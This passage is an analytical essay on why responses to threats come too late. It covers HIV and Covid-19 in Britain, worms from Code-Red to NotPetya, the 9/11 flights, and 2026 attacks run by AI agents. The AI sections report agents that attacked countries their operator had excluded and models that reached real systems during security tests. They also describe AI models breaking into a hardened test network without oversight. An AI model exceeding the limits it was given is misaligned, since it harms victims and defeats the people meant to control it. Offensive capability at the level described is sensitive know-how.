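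Oster offers a further reason for the weak response. A man who expects to live another 11 years loses only one of them to a disease that kills after ten, while a man who expects another 50 loses 40. People who face many other dangers therefore have less reason to avoid HIV. The data fit this idea. People in places without malaria cut their risky behaviour considerably, while the estimates show an increase in places with a lot of malaria. Young women also responded less where many women died in childbirth. Fear of one disease has less effect where others are common, so it is less likely to protect poor countries.

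Knowledge is a more disputed explanation. Oster found no stronger response in areas where more people knew how to avoid infection, though the measures of knowledge were rough. Greenwood, Kircher and colleagues (2019), in *An Equilibrium Model of the African HIV/AIDS Epidemic*, reached a different conclusion for Malawi, where new infections peaked in 1994 at 21.8 a year per 1,000 uninfected people. When they raised the share of informed people in their model to match surveys, modelled new infections fell between 1996 and 2004 by about as much as actual ones. But the model assumes that informed people weigh their risks rationally and change their behaviour accordingly, so it shows only that better knowledge could explain the decline.

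The share of Malawian adults living with HIV kept rising for five years after new infections peaked, and it was still 12% in 2004. If 12% are infected and each dies after about ten years, AIDS kills 1.2% of all adults every year, or almost a quarter of the adult population over two decades. Drug treatment didn't begin in Malawi until the mid-2000s, and there is still no vaccine, so people kept dying even though the response had limited the share infected.

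Treatment can also make people less cautious. In the model of Greenwood and colleagues, people take more risks when they fear infection less, and treated patients live longer and so have more time to infect others. These effects roughly cancel the benefit of making patients less infectious, so prevalence hardly changes until more than half of infected people are treated. Deaths can still fall sharply while prevalence stays constant, because treated patients live longer.

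### Britain in March 2020

The British government knew about Covid-19 in January 2020. Its scientists could test for the virus, and the government had the money and legal powers to act. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry summed up the response of the country's four governments as "too little, too late" (*Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, November 2025).

Heather Hallett, chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, called February 2020 a lost month in her statement accompanying the Inquiry's report. According to the Inquiry, the governments already knew of a worst case in which up to 80% of the population would catch the virus. The Doctor, the magazine of the British Medical Association, notes that the prime minister did not chair a meeting of the government's emergency committee until 2 March, although the virus was spreading in Italy. Scientific advice was also slow. Neil Ferguson, who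 led the epidemic modelling at Imperial College London, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that his group published an estimate of the infection fatality rate on 11 February. The official modelling committee included such estimates in its consensus statement only after 1 March, because it first wanted comparable results from several groups.

On 16 March the government advised people to keep their distance from others and told households with symptoms to stay at home. On 23 March it made staying at home compulsory. The Inquiry concluded that a lockdown one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July by 48%, or about 23,000. It also thought that earlier restrictions might have shortened the lockdown or made it unnecessary.

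Ferguson later estimated that the epidemic was doubling every 3.7 to 4.2 days in mid-March. At that pace, infections grow by a factor of 3.2 to 3.7 in a week. If every later stage of the epidemic had started from a level that much lower, first-wave deaths would have been about 70% lower. The Inquiry's 48% corresponds to less than one doubling in the week, so it isn't extreme. Growth may already have been slowing as people reacted to the news.

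A week's delay also makes the restrictions last longer, because infections usually fall more slowly than they rose. A government that waits a week to spare the economy starts its lockdown with 3.2 to 3.7 times as many infections. If infections then halve every two weeks, it has to keep the economy closed for another 23 to 26 days to bring them down to the same level.

### Objections to the 23,000

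In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation wrote to the Inquiry about how it had presented the figure. The regulator's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* said that the report's executive summary overstated the figure's certainty by saying that modelling had "established" it. It also said that the figure did not describe a lockdown on 16 March with no earlier measures. Ferguson had confirmed to the regulator that the model started both the lockdown and the voluntary measures a week earlier, so the advice to take those measures would have begun on 9 March.

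The Inquiry's secretary accepted in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that "established" was too strong, and noted that the main report said an earlier lockdown "could have" had this effect. Connah added that the conclusion rested on all the evidence the Inquiry had heard and was unchanged. That may be a fair defence of the judgement that Britain acted too late, but we still can't tell from the figure how many lives the legal order alone would have saved.

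Wood and colleagues doubt that the lockdown turned the epidemic around at all. They used daily deaths and the known delay between infection and death, a median of about 23 days, to work out when people had caught the virus. They estimated that in England infections had peaked and R had fallen below 1 before 23 March. A separate survey that asked people with antibodies when their symptoms had begun suggested a slightly earlier peak. Of the ten countries they studied, England, Italy and the Netherlands clearly had an R below 1 before their first lockdowns, and most of the others had an R near 1.

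The model behind the 23,000 figure shows infections rising until just before the lockdown. Wood and colleagues attribute this to the model's assumptions, which let the contact rate change direction only at 12 chosen dates. When Wood and Wit refitted the model with a more flexible contact rate and corrected several other values, it also showed infections peaking before the lockdown. They also point out that governments lock down only while cases are still rising, and that cases always fall eventually. Cases will therefore fall after a lockdown whether or not the lockdown caused the fall.

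The Inquiry rejects the view that the lockdown was wrong, and Wood and colleagues agree that lockdowns probably made infections fall faster. Their reconstruction also has weaknesses, since they infer R from a simple epidemic model and smooth the data. But even if they are right, the delay did harm, so their criticism weakens the case for the legal order much more than the case for acting sooner. If fear and the advice of 16 March had already brought R below 1, the same fear and advice a week earlier would have done so when far fewer people were infected.

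Philipson argued that public health programmes add less when governments act slowly, because by then the growth of the disease has already persuaded many people to protect themselves. Britain's lockdown may have added little because it came late.

The 23,000 figure is also not an estimate for the whole pandemic. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* notes that the report does not suggest the final toll would have been lower than the 227,000 deaths recorded in Britain by 2023. People spared in the spring could have caught the virus in the winter, although many would probably have been vaccinated first.

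### Four causes of failure

These epidemics failed to provoke a sufficient response for four different reasons, and a deadlier disease would not have helped with all of them.

| What was missing | Clearest example | What a deadlier disease would change |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Smallpox in Mexico in 1520 | More fear, but no better idea of what to do |
| A visible signal | HIV before 1981 | Nothing while infected people still feel well |
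| Capacity | Households with nobody left to nurse the sick | More patients need care, so the response weakens |
| A decision | Britain in early March 2020 | Governments would probably act sooner |

Sumner's argument is most convincing when a society has the means to respond and only needs to decide to. The British government would hardly have waited until 23 March to lock down if it had expected a tenth of infected people to die. In Mexico, a more severe epidemic might have made things worse, because even fewer people would have been able to fetch water and food.

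Most failures combine several of these causes. Britain decided late partly because its signal was poor. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, officials knew by 13 March that true cases were several times higher than they had estimated. Britain could process more than 6,000 tests a day by 20 March, and a fraction of these would have been enough for a random survey of the population, according to Wood and colleagues. The first such survey began on 25 April. With HIV, the signal arrived in 1981 and a blood test in 1985, but many people still lacked treatment or a strong enough reason to change their lives.

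Knowledge is the easiest of the four to supply today. Scientists identified HIV about two years after the first reports of AIDS, while Chinese researchers published the genome of the Covid-19 virus within weeks of the first reported cases. But they could do this only because patients in Wuhan had fallen visibly ill. If a disease causes no symptoms for years, faster sequencing helps only if someone is already testing healthy people for infections nobody has described.

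## Computer worms and hijackings: what stopped them and when

A computer worm can reach most of its targets within a day, and sometimes within minutes. Researchers can often work out from its network traffic whether people stopped it, or whether it ran out of vulnerable machines, clogged the network or stopped because its author had programmed it to. The hijackings of 11 September 2001 are a different kind of case, in which some victims learned what was happening during the attack.

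### Code-Red stopped on schedule

The Code-Red worm began to spread widely at about 10:00 UTC on 19 July 2001, 23 days after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it exploited. The number of infected machines doubled about every 37 minutes (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003, *Inside the Slammer Worm*). At that rate, one infected machine becomes 360,000 in a little over 11 hours. The worm stopped spreading at midnight UTC because its author had programmed it to switch to attacking the White House website on the 20th of each month. SpaceDaily reported that the attack failed because the White House changed the site's IP address in time.

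The worm's traffic had already begun to fall at about 20:00. The simplest epidemic model can't explain this, because its infected machines never recover and keep searching for victims at a constant rate. Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002), in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, added congestion and human countermeasures. Suppose that S of N vulnerable machines are still susceptible and I are currently infected. In their model, new infections occur at the rate

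β₀ (1 − I/N)³ S I,

where β₀ is the initial infection rate. The term in brackets represents congestion, and when 40% of the machines are infected it slows the worm to about a fifth of its initial rate. People also clean infected machines at a steady rate and protect healthy ones faster as the total number of victims grows. That total never falls, so their caution doesn't fade as it does in many of the epidemic models.

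With both congestion and human countermeasures included, the model reproduced the fall in traffic. It also implied that the worm had infected about 60% of vulnerable machines by 19:00, compared with nearly all in an earlier model without these effects. In this model, congestion alone would only have delayed the remaining infections. Countermeasures would have permanently protected some machines, but with the values that Zou and colleagues chose, a worm that never stopped would still have infected about three quarters of the total.

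The fit doesn't tell us how much people did, because Zou and colleagues chose five values to make the curves match. They also read from a graph that more than 150,000 of some 350,000 infected machines had become inactive before midnight. Moore, Shannon and Brown, who collected those data, wrote in *Code-Red* that only a few machines dropped out during the day through repair, restarting or filtering, and that most stopped in the last hour. Some of these may have had fast clocks, since the worm took the date from the machine it was on.

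Other machines may have stopped sending traffic because their owners switched them off before going home. When the worm returned in August, the number of infected machines rose at around eight in the morning, local time, and fell in the afternoon and evening as office workers switched off their computers. On 19 July, 44% of the infected machines were in the United States, and traffic began to fall at 4 pm New York time. Whatever caused the slowdown, Moore and colleagues concluded that the worm would have infected more machines if its author hadn't programmed it to stop.

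### Slammer ran out of machines

Slammer began to spread just before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. At that pace, the worm would spread from one machine to 75,000 in about two minutes and twenty seconds. Growth slowed after about three minutes because many networks could not carry more of its traffic, but the worm still reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

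Within an hour, many network engineers were blocking the worm's traffic, which was easy to recognise and block without disturbing much else. Moore and colleagues found that this relieved the networks but did not limit the number of infections, because the worm had already reached almost every machine it could infect.

Congestion did little to limit the final number of infections, and it caused most of the harm. Airlines cancelled flights, cash machines failed, and emergency call staff in Bellevue, Washington, lost their data-entry terminals. But congestion also alerted engineers to the worm. Moore and colleagues thought that if Slammer had stopped searching for victims after ten minutes, engineers would probably have needed hours or days to identify the attack and might never have found many of the infected machines.

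Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines, about a fifth as many as Code-Red, although its numbers doubled roughly 260 times as fast. Its spread was limited by the number of machines with the flaw it used, which was smaller than for Code-Red. Slammer was not programmed to destroy data. If it had been, the limit would have been the same, and engineers would have acted too late to prevent the damage.

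### WannaCry and the part played by luck

WannaCry locked the files on infected computers and demanded payment to release them. It began to spread shortly before 08:00 UTC on Friday 12 May 2017 and affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), which examined its effects on England's National Health Service (NHS). The worm locked devices at 34 of England's 236 NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and other services. Another 46 reported disruption, some because they had shut down their own systems as a precaution. NHS England estimated that hospitals cancelled more than 19,000 appointments.

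Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher who blogs as MalwareTech, came home from lunch at about 2:30 that afternoon, British time, and obtained a copy of the worm. He saw that it contacted a web address nobody owned, so he registered the address. The worm shut itself down whenever it got an answer from that address, so the registration stopped it from locking more computers. He learned this only in the evening, after a colleague had mistakenly told him that the registration had triggered the worm (MalwareTech, 2017, *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks*).

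In *Prepared Testimony of Salim Neino* (2017), Neino, who ran Hutchins's employer, Kryptos Logic, puts the discovery of the address at about 14:00 UTC. Wikipedia's *WannaCry ransomware attack* says the registration halted the worm at 15:03. By either account, stopping the worm took six to seven hours. NHS England declared a major incident at 15:00 UTC and took over coordination of the response at 17:45, after the worm had stopped locking computers.

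Security researchers disagree about how lucky this was. Mackenzie, in *WannaCry Aftershock*, calls it a lucky break, while Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017) says it was no accident. Hutchins had registered several thousand such addresses over the previous year because they help researchers track infected computers and sometimes take control of the malware. Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) argues that somebody was bound to register the address because this is common practice. That is probably right, but registering it wouldn't have stopped the worm if the worm hadn't been written to shut down in response. Hutchins suspected that its creators had included the check in a clumsy attempt to hide from researchers.

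If WannaCry grew steadily from one computer to 200,000 in six to seven hours, it doubled every 20 to 25 minutes. At that rate, registering the address an hour later would have allowed five to eight times as many infections, as long as enough vulnerable computers remained. Kryptos Logic thought the worm could plausibly have infected tens of millions of computers, but the company's estimates are rough. In May 2017 it thought WannaCry had disrupted a few hundred thousand computers before the registration, but in June Neino told Congress that the worm might have affected one to two million.

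The defenders were also lucky. MalwareTech warned that the attackers could remove the check and try again, but the new versions that appeared after about a day still contained a check, only on different addresses. Researchers registered those addresses too, and the new versions hardly spread. Unknown attackers tried to knock the servers behind the original address offline, which would have let the worm spread again, but engineers kept them running. WannaCry never disappeared completely. The security company Sophos recorded more than 4.3 million attacks in August 2019, most of them from 11 altered versions, but described the worm as increasingly broken.

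### NotPetya and Maersk's recovery

On 27 June 2017, about six weeks after WannaCry, a program called NotPetya struck companies in Ukraine and spread to businesses around the world. It looked like ransomware, but victims couldn't recover their computers even if they paid. *Inside a Domain Controller Nightmare* (Bekker, 2018) describes the common view that Russia had designed it to attack Ukraine. The White House later put the total damage at roughly $10 billion. Researchers couldn't stop it by registering a web address, and in many companies it had done its damage before staff could disconnect their machines. It spread mainly inside the networks it had entered, so it stopped largely because it ran out of machines to infect there.

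Maersk, then the world's largest shipping company, lost its core systems in offices and ports to NotPetya, and its staff kept cargo moving by hand. Business Knowledge's *Maersk's NotPetya Meltdown* reports that the company rebuilt about 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers and lost $250 million to $300 million.

To rebuild its network, Maersk needed the records that determine who may log in to which systems, and its staff could find only one intact server that held them. The server was in Ghana, where a power cut had taken it offline just before the attack, according to The Cipher Brief's *Ruminations on the Most Devastating Cyber Attack in History*. Without it, the recovery would presumably have taken longer and cost more.

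People therefore limited the damage at Maersk even though they were too late to limit the spread. They succeeded only because one copy happened to be out of the worm's reach. A company can arrange this deliberately by keeping backups disconnected from its network, where they survive however fast a worm spreads.

### Four flights on 11 September 2001

The hijackers of 11 September 2001 planned to crash four passenger planes into buildings, and they depended on the passengers not knowing this. Earlier hijackers had usually wanted hostages, so passengers had good reason to sit still and wait. On the first plane, a hijacker tried to tell the passengers that everything would be okay if nobody moved, but he broadcast the message to air traffic controllers by mistake. Five minutes before the plane hit the World Trade Center, passengers at the back still thought there was a routine medical emergency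 in first class.

The times in the table come from the 9/11 Commission's *We Have Some Planes*, the opening chapter of the official inquiry's report.

| Flight | Hijacking began | Crash | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | About 8:14 | 8:46:40, North Tower | 32 minutes |
| United 175 | 8:42 to 8:46 | 9:03:11, South Tower | 17 to 21 minutes |
| American 77 | 8:51 to 8:54 | 9:37:46, Pentagon | 44 to 47 minutes |
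| United 93 | 9:28 | 10:03:11, a field in Pennsylvania | 35 minutes |

Both World Trade Center towers were already burning when the hijackers attacked the crew of Flight 93. Passengers phoned people on the ground, and at least five of the calls included news of the World Trade Center, according to Vision's *9/11 Timeline*, which quotes the 9/11 Commission. The passengers voted on whether to rush the hijackers and began their assault at 9:57. The plane crashed six minutes later, about 20 minutes' flying time from Washington, where the target was probably the Capitol or the White House. The crash killed all 44 people on board and nobody on the ground.

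Time mattered as well as news from the ground. At 8:59 a passenger on Flight 175 told his mother that people were thinking of storming the cockpit, and a minute later another passenger guessed that the hijackers meant to fly into a building. They seem to have understood the danger but had only about four minutes left. Knowledge and time made a revolt possible but didn't guarantee one. The hijackers held Flight 77 for longer than Flight 93, and at least one passenger learned of the earlier crashes by phone, yet the Commission describes no revolt there.

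Flight 93 also took off at 8:42, more than 25 minutes late, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *When Terror Hit Home* (2021). If it had left on time and the hijackers had still waited 46 minutes, they would have attacked at about 9:03 or earlier, around the time the second tower was hit. The passengers could still have heard about both towers before the flight ended, but the reports might have been more confused.

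### Learning during an attack and between attacks

The passengers on Flight 93 learned about the attack while it was still going on, and acting on what they learned reduced its damage. Learning between attacks can only reduce the harm from later attacks. Among the four computer attacks, only WannaCry's spread was clearly cut short by learning, and even then Hutchins stopped the worm before he understood how.

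| Attack | Doubling time | Response delay | What stopped the spread | Final size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code-Red, July 2001 | 37 minutes | Up to 10 hours, if people caused the slowdown | Its own schedule | 359,000 machines |
| Slammer | 8.5 seconds | Up to an hour | Almost no vulnerable machines left | At least 75,000 machines |
| WannaCry | Perhaps 20 to 25 minutes | 6 to 7 hours | Registration of a web address | More than 200,000 machines |
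| NotPetya | No good estimate | Too long to save many networks | Mainly a lack of further machines within reach | About $10 billion in damage |
| 11 September hijackings | Does not apply | 29 minutes on Flight 93 | Passengers, on one plane of four | Nearly 3,000 deaths |

People can learn from an attack in progress only if news of it reaches them before the attack does. On 11 September, more than an hour passed between the first hijacking and the last, long enough for news to reach Flight 93 by phone. But the airlines had scheduled all four take-offs within 25 minutes. If every plane had left on time and the hijackers had struck at the same time, nobody on board could have learned from what had happened on another plane. The Slammer worm came close to a simultaneous attack, because it reached most of its victims before anyone could warn them.

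Learning between attacks has no such time limit, but in computer security it has often been slow. The news heavily covered Code-Red's expected return on 1 August 2001. Yet Moore and colleagues, who tested a sample of the original victims every day, found that the number of repaired machines grew by only about 1.5% a day in the last week of July. When the worm came back, it infected about 275,000 machines within a day, 23% fewer than in July. The repaired share rose sharply only after the worm returned, from 32% to 64%.

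Later victims also had time to prepare. A patch for the flaw that Slammer exploited had been available for about six months before the worm spread. Before WannaCry, NHS Digital, which ran the health service's computer security programme, had warned hospitals in March and April 2017 to update their systems. It had inspected 88 trusts, and none had passed.

Such delays occur because updates can interrupt work that runs around the clock or break older programs, and because many organisations lack the staff to install them. Stopping WannaCry may even have made its remaining victims slower to discover the problem. After Hutchins registered the address, newly infected computers showed no symptoms, so their owners had little reason to repair them. Neino told Congress that over two days in June, Kryptos Logic had blocked about 275,000 infection attempts at one American hospital, which probably still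 didn't know about the problem.

Within days of the 11 September attacks, almost everyone who boarded a plane knew that hijackers might intend to kill them all. Passengers needed no equipment or training to act on that knowledge, so the same tactic would have been much harder to repeat a week later. But the knowledge helped only against hijackings, and terrorists could choose another method.

Attackers also learn between attacks. The first version of Code-Red, released on 12 July 2001, spread slowly because of a programming mistake, but a corrected version was spreading one week later. That version infected hundreds of thousands of machines and came back in August. Even after that, about a third of the machines that Moore and colleagues could test were still vulnerable.

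## Attacks on computers run by AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model plans and carries out a task step by step. It can adapt to each network it enters, much as a skilled human intruder would, whereas a worm's programmer has to decide in advance what the worm will do on every machine it reaches. One person can run hundreds of agents at once, as somebody did in August 2026.

### The PaperCut campaign

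Schools and companies use a program called PaperCut to manage their printers. In late August 2026 its maker confirmed that attackers were exploiting two flaws in the program and released emergency patches. On 31 August an operator, probably a Russian speaker, began using AI to attack organisations that ran PaperCut on their own servers. GreyNoise, a security company that studies attackers by luring them to machines it controls, describes the attacks in *Agents Gone Wild*. It counted at least 440 compromised servers in 48 countries and identified 395 organisations that owned them.

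Markovic (2026) reports in *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* that the agents' operator started with an empty workspace and broke into the first real victim less than four hours later. Gaining full control of a victim's network took another two hours. The operator then used hundreds of agents, which at one point compromised 11 organisations in 26 seconds. At that pace they would have needed about 16 minutes to compromise all 395, so hardly any victim could have warned another.

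The agents took login details from 280 victims and more sensitive system secrets from 147, but they gained full control of the network at only 12 organisations, or 3% of those identified. These takeovers were fast, taking between five and 144 minutes from the initial break-in. An American high school lost control of its network in seven minutes. We can't tell from the published figures whether defenders stopped the agents at the other 383 organisations, whether those networks were better protected, or whether the agents moved on.

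GreyNoise does not report that the attack spread from one victim to the next. A worm speeds up as it grows, because each infected machine attacks others, but the pace of this campaign depended on how many agents the operator could run. At 11 organisations every 26 seconds, another hour would have added about 1,500 victims, if that many were left to attack. A worm that doubles every 20 minutes grows eightfold in an hour, however large it already is. Responding late to a campaign like this one therefore does less harm than responding late to a large worm, but the early victims have even less time to react.

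GreyNoise did not establish what ended the campaign, and it planned to keep monitoring the attacker. The patches are an obvious candidate, since they closed the flaws the agents relied on. Blocking could also have ended it, because the attacks came from one internet address that GreyNoise had been tracking since early July. The operator may instead have run out of exposed servers, as Slammer ran out of machines, or had enough victims. The Hacker News' *PaperCut Attacker Uses Hundreds of AI Agents to Compromise 440+ Instances* (2026) quotes an analyst at Blackpoint Cyber, which also investigated. The analyst thought the behaviour fitted an attacker collecting access for later use but couldn't confirm the aim.

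Records of failed attempts would help decide between these explanations. If patching ended the campaign, a growing share of attempts should have failed before it stopped, whereas if the operator lost interest, many attempts would still have been succeeding at the end.

The operator also tried to restrain the agents with a list of 28 countries to avoid, but GreyNoise found victims in several of them, including Russia, China and Pakistan. Security researchers had similar trouble that summer. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. An attacker's restraint therefore limits damage less dependably when agents carry out the attack, because they can go further than the attacker wants.

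### How soon attackers exploit a flaw

The exploit window is the time between when a software flaw is discovered or disclosed and when it is first used in an attack. Code-Red's victims had weeks to install a patch before the worm struck, and Slammer's had months. PaperCut's customers had a few days at most before the agents attacked, and other attackers were already exploiting the flaws when the company confirmed them.

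In its annual security report for July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft (2026) wrote that AI has compressed the security cycle "from days to minutes", which describes a trend and doesn't measure any one step. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives a more specific result in *Open-weight models*, a collection of its findings. In October 2026 it reported that GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, had turned the published code of security fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers publish this code before users receive the update that contains the fix, so until then users can't protect themselves by updating promptly.

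Attackers may not need to see a patch to find the flaw it fixes. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anil Madhavapeddy, who helps maintain the OCaml programming language. Madhavapeddy's AI agents found a flaw from only a rough idea of what it concerned, and could have done so well before the patch was public. Open-source projects usually let only a few people know about a new flaw until a patch is ready. The programmer Simon Willison commented that this practice no longer seems compatible with such fast discovery.

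A reader commented under Schneier's post that the mean time to exploit in M-Trends, an annual security report, was minus seven days. This means that attacks began, on average, seven days before the patch came out. The average can mislead because a few flaws that attackers exploited secretly for months can pull it below zero even if attackers are slow to exploit the rest.

When attackers exploit flaws sooner, the added harm depends on how quickly organisations install patches. Suppose a company installs updates once a month. Each flaw then stays open for an average of 15 days after its patch appears. If attackers need 30 days to exploit a flaw, the company is always in time. If they need one day, it is exposed for an average of 14 days, and if they need only an hour, for about 15. Once attackers are much faster than the company's monthly routine, further speed adds little exposure, and nearly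 all of the exposure comes from the company's own delay. But installing patches sooner can't prevent attacks that come before the patch is available.

Attackers also steal data sooner after they get in. BusinessWorld's *AI-driven cyberattacks now breach systems in 72 minutes, study finds* describes a review of more than 750 incidents in 2025, in which the time attackers needed to steal data fell to 72 minutes, from 285 the year before. The review was done by Unit 42, part of a company that sells security products. Unit 42 attributes the change to AI, but other causes are possible, such as attackers choosing easier victims or stealing less.

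### A hardened network with nobody on guard

Most of PaperCut's victims probably had ordinary defences. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test of AI models against a much better defended network. The network, called Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive research. AISI spent five months building it with help from a security firm and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

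No model had completed the institute's earlier simulation of a small, weakly defended company network until April. The institute had built a weak path into its earlier networks for models to find, but Zero Energy had no such path, and the models did original security research to get in. AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy to withstand attacks for much longer.

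However, the network had no security team. Automated software protected the individual machines, but no person or AI system responded to the intrusion. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists further limits. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. One of Windows' protections was off for technical reasons, the machines lacked patches from September 2026 onwards, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was also small, with no cloud services, real users or forgotten old systems. Cloud services and monitoring might make a real company harder to attack, while careless users and old systems might make it easier. AISI also thought the models could do better with a larger budget or human guidance.

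The test therefore measures how long a capable model needs when nobody interferes. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours in its median run and cost $429 in model usage. GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

To illustrate how much those hours could help defenders, suppose that a security team has a 20% chance each hour of noticing an intruder and shutting it out. The table gives the chance that the intruder gains full control first, and includes two takeovers from the PaperCut campaign for comparison.

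| Intrusion | Time to full control | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| PaperCut, American high school | 7 minutes | 97% |
| PaperCut, slowest takeover | 144 minutes | 59% |
| Zero Energy, fastest run of GPT-6.2 Astra | 5.3 hours | 31% |
| Zero Energy, median for GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 hours | 3% |
| Zero Energy, median for GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours | Below 0.01% |

The comparison is loose because the PaperCut agents used a different model, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and attacked many kinds of real networks. But it suggests that strong defences gain time even when they don't keep an intruder out, and that this time helps little unless someone is watching the network. It also shows how quickly the advantage can disappear, since GPT-6.2 Astra was nearly three times as fast as GPT-6 Astra and several hundred times as likely to finish.

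The rate of 20% an hour is invented, and a real rate would depend on how visible the intruder is. A fast agent that tries everything at once may set off more alarms per hour than a patient human. If so, and if defenders can act on an alarm within minutes, the fastest attacks would succeed less often than the table implies.

A response that nearly always protects one organisation can still leave many victims when attacks are cheap. At a 3% chance of success, an operator who attacked 395 networks like Zero Energy could expect to take over about 13 of them if every attempt needed 15.4 hours, and would pay at most about $66,000 for the model. In its reaction to the test, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC describes the progress of AI models as changing the risk calculation for all organisations.

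### Repairing flaws, and the cost of haste

Defenders use AI to find flaws too. According to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, patched more than a thousand in one month. When the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cited these figures on 3 November, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks.

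Three weeks later the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Both statements could be true if attackers were using AI for attacks they would otherwise have made by hand, or if incident reports arrived late. The NCSC's statement at least makes it harder to argue that the danger exists only in tests. One of the AI tools involved was reportedly behind a break-in at the European Commission in October.

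The NCSC also found that none of the weaknesses exploited in these attacks were new, and that well-known precautions could have prevented nearly all of them. The tools generated so much activity that defenders could easily detect them, though later tools may be stealthier. Microsoft still considers secure logins and tight control of administrator accounts the best safeguards. These conclusions apply to the attackers of autumn 2026, who mostly used cheap models and known techniques. Zero Energy already had many such precautions, but they were not enough against the strongest models when nobody was on guard.

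Tsarfaty and Begam (2026), in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, found that real attacks concentrate on a small, high-impact subset of known flaws, so a company can patch those first. But that pattern reflects which flaws attackers have found worth the effort. If a model can build an attack for $1,000 or less, flaws that attackers used to ignore may become worth exploiting.

Finding a flaw is also easier to automate than defending a live system. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that an attacking agent gets a clear signal when it succeeds, but there is often no clear sign of whether a defending agent has prevented anything. A defending agent's mistakes also do more damage, because a bad patch or an overcautious firewall rule can shut down the business it was meant to protect, while a failed attack usually does the attacker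 little harm. Chismon therefore wants a person to weigh each defensive action and be accountable for it, and thinks companies should begin with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise threat reports.

This makes it harder to defend against fast attacks. A person who took 15 minutes to approve cutting off a server would have decided too late to save the American high school's network. Defenders can avoid some of these delays by authorising certain actions in advance. The NCSC suggests judging the risk of automating an action by how far it reaches, how much harm it could do, how critical the system is, how predictable the result is and whether someone can reverse it. By those tests, disconnecting a print server for an hour is a good candidate for automation, but rewriting the rules for a hospital's whole network is not.

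A hurried defence can also do widespread damage, even when there is no attacker. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update meant to help its software recognise new kinds of attack. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. CrowdStrike withdrew it within an hour and a half, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand. If the company had sent the update to a small group of customers first, far fewer computers would have crashed. But everyone else would then wait longer for protection, and that delay matters more as attacks get faster.

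### Why the predicted catastrophes have not happened

People have long expected a cyber catastrophe. In 2010 *The Economist* illustrated the threat with a city skyline under attack, and an American defence secretary later warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor". *The Digital Security Equilibrium*, an essay from the University of Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, points out that official statistics in most developed countries attribute no deaths to cyberattacks. Health care comes closest to being an exception. A 2023 study estimated that ransomware attacks on American hospitals killed between 42 and 67 patients insured by Medicare, the public scheme mainly for older people, from 2016 to 2021.

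The essay gives three reasons for this record. Societies rarely leave human safety entirely to computers. Very few groups have had the skill to carry out the most destructive attacks, and those groups, mostly states, have had reasons to hold back. And defenders can use the same tools as attackers, so neither side has gained a lasting advantage.

Keeping people in charge of safety is the most reliable of these limits, because it doesn't depend on stopping the attack. When Britain's air traffic control system failed by accident in August 2023, airlines cancelled large numbers of flights, but the planes already in the air landed safely using backup communications and manual flying. Train signals are similarly designed so that trains stop if the signals fail. A faster attack would not change this. However, keeping people in charge limits deaths much more than financial losses. NotPetya caused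 about $10 billion in damage without any comparable loss of life.

AI weakens the limit on skill most, as the essay argues. It makes attacks cheaper and easier, and a terrorist group that obtained powerful tools would have fewer reasons than China or Russia to hold back. The PaperCut campaign partly supports this view, since one operator could attack hundreds of organisations in many countries. But breaking into a print server falls far short of switching off a power grid, and nobody knows what the operator meant to do with the access.

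The absence of a catastrophic attack so far is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the chance of one had been 5% a year since 2010, there would still have been a 44% probability of seeing none in sixteen years. The record makes a chance of 20% a year very unlikely, but it gives little help in telling whether the chance is 1% or 5%, and even less in predicting what it will be once AI has made attacks cheaper.

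### The adaptation buffer

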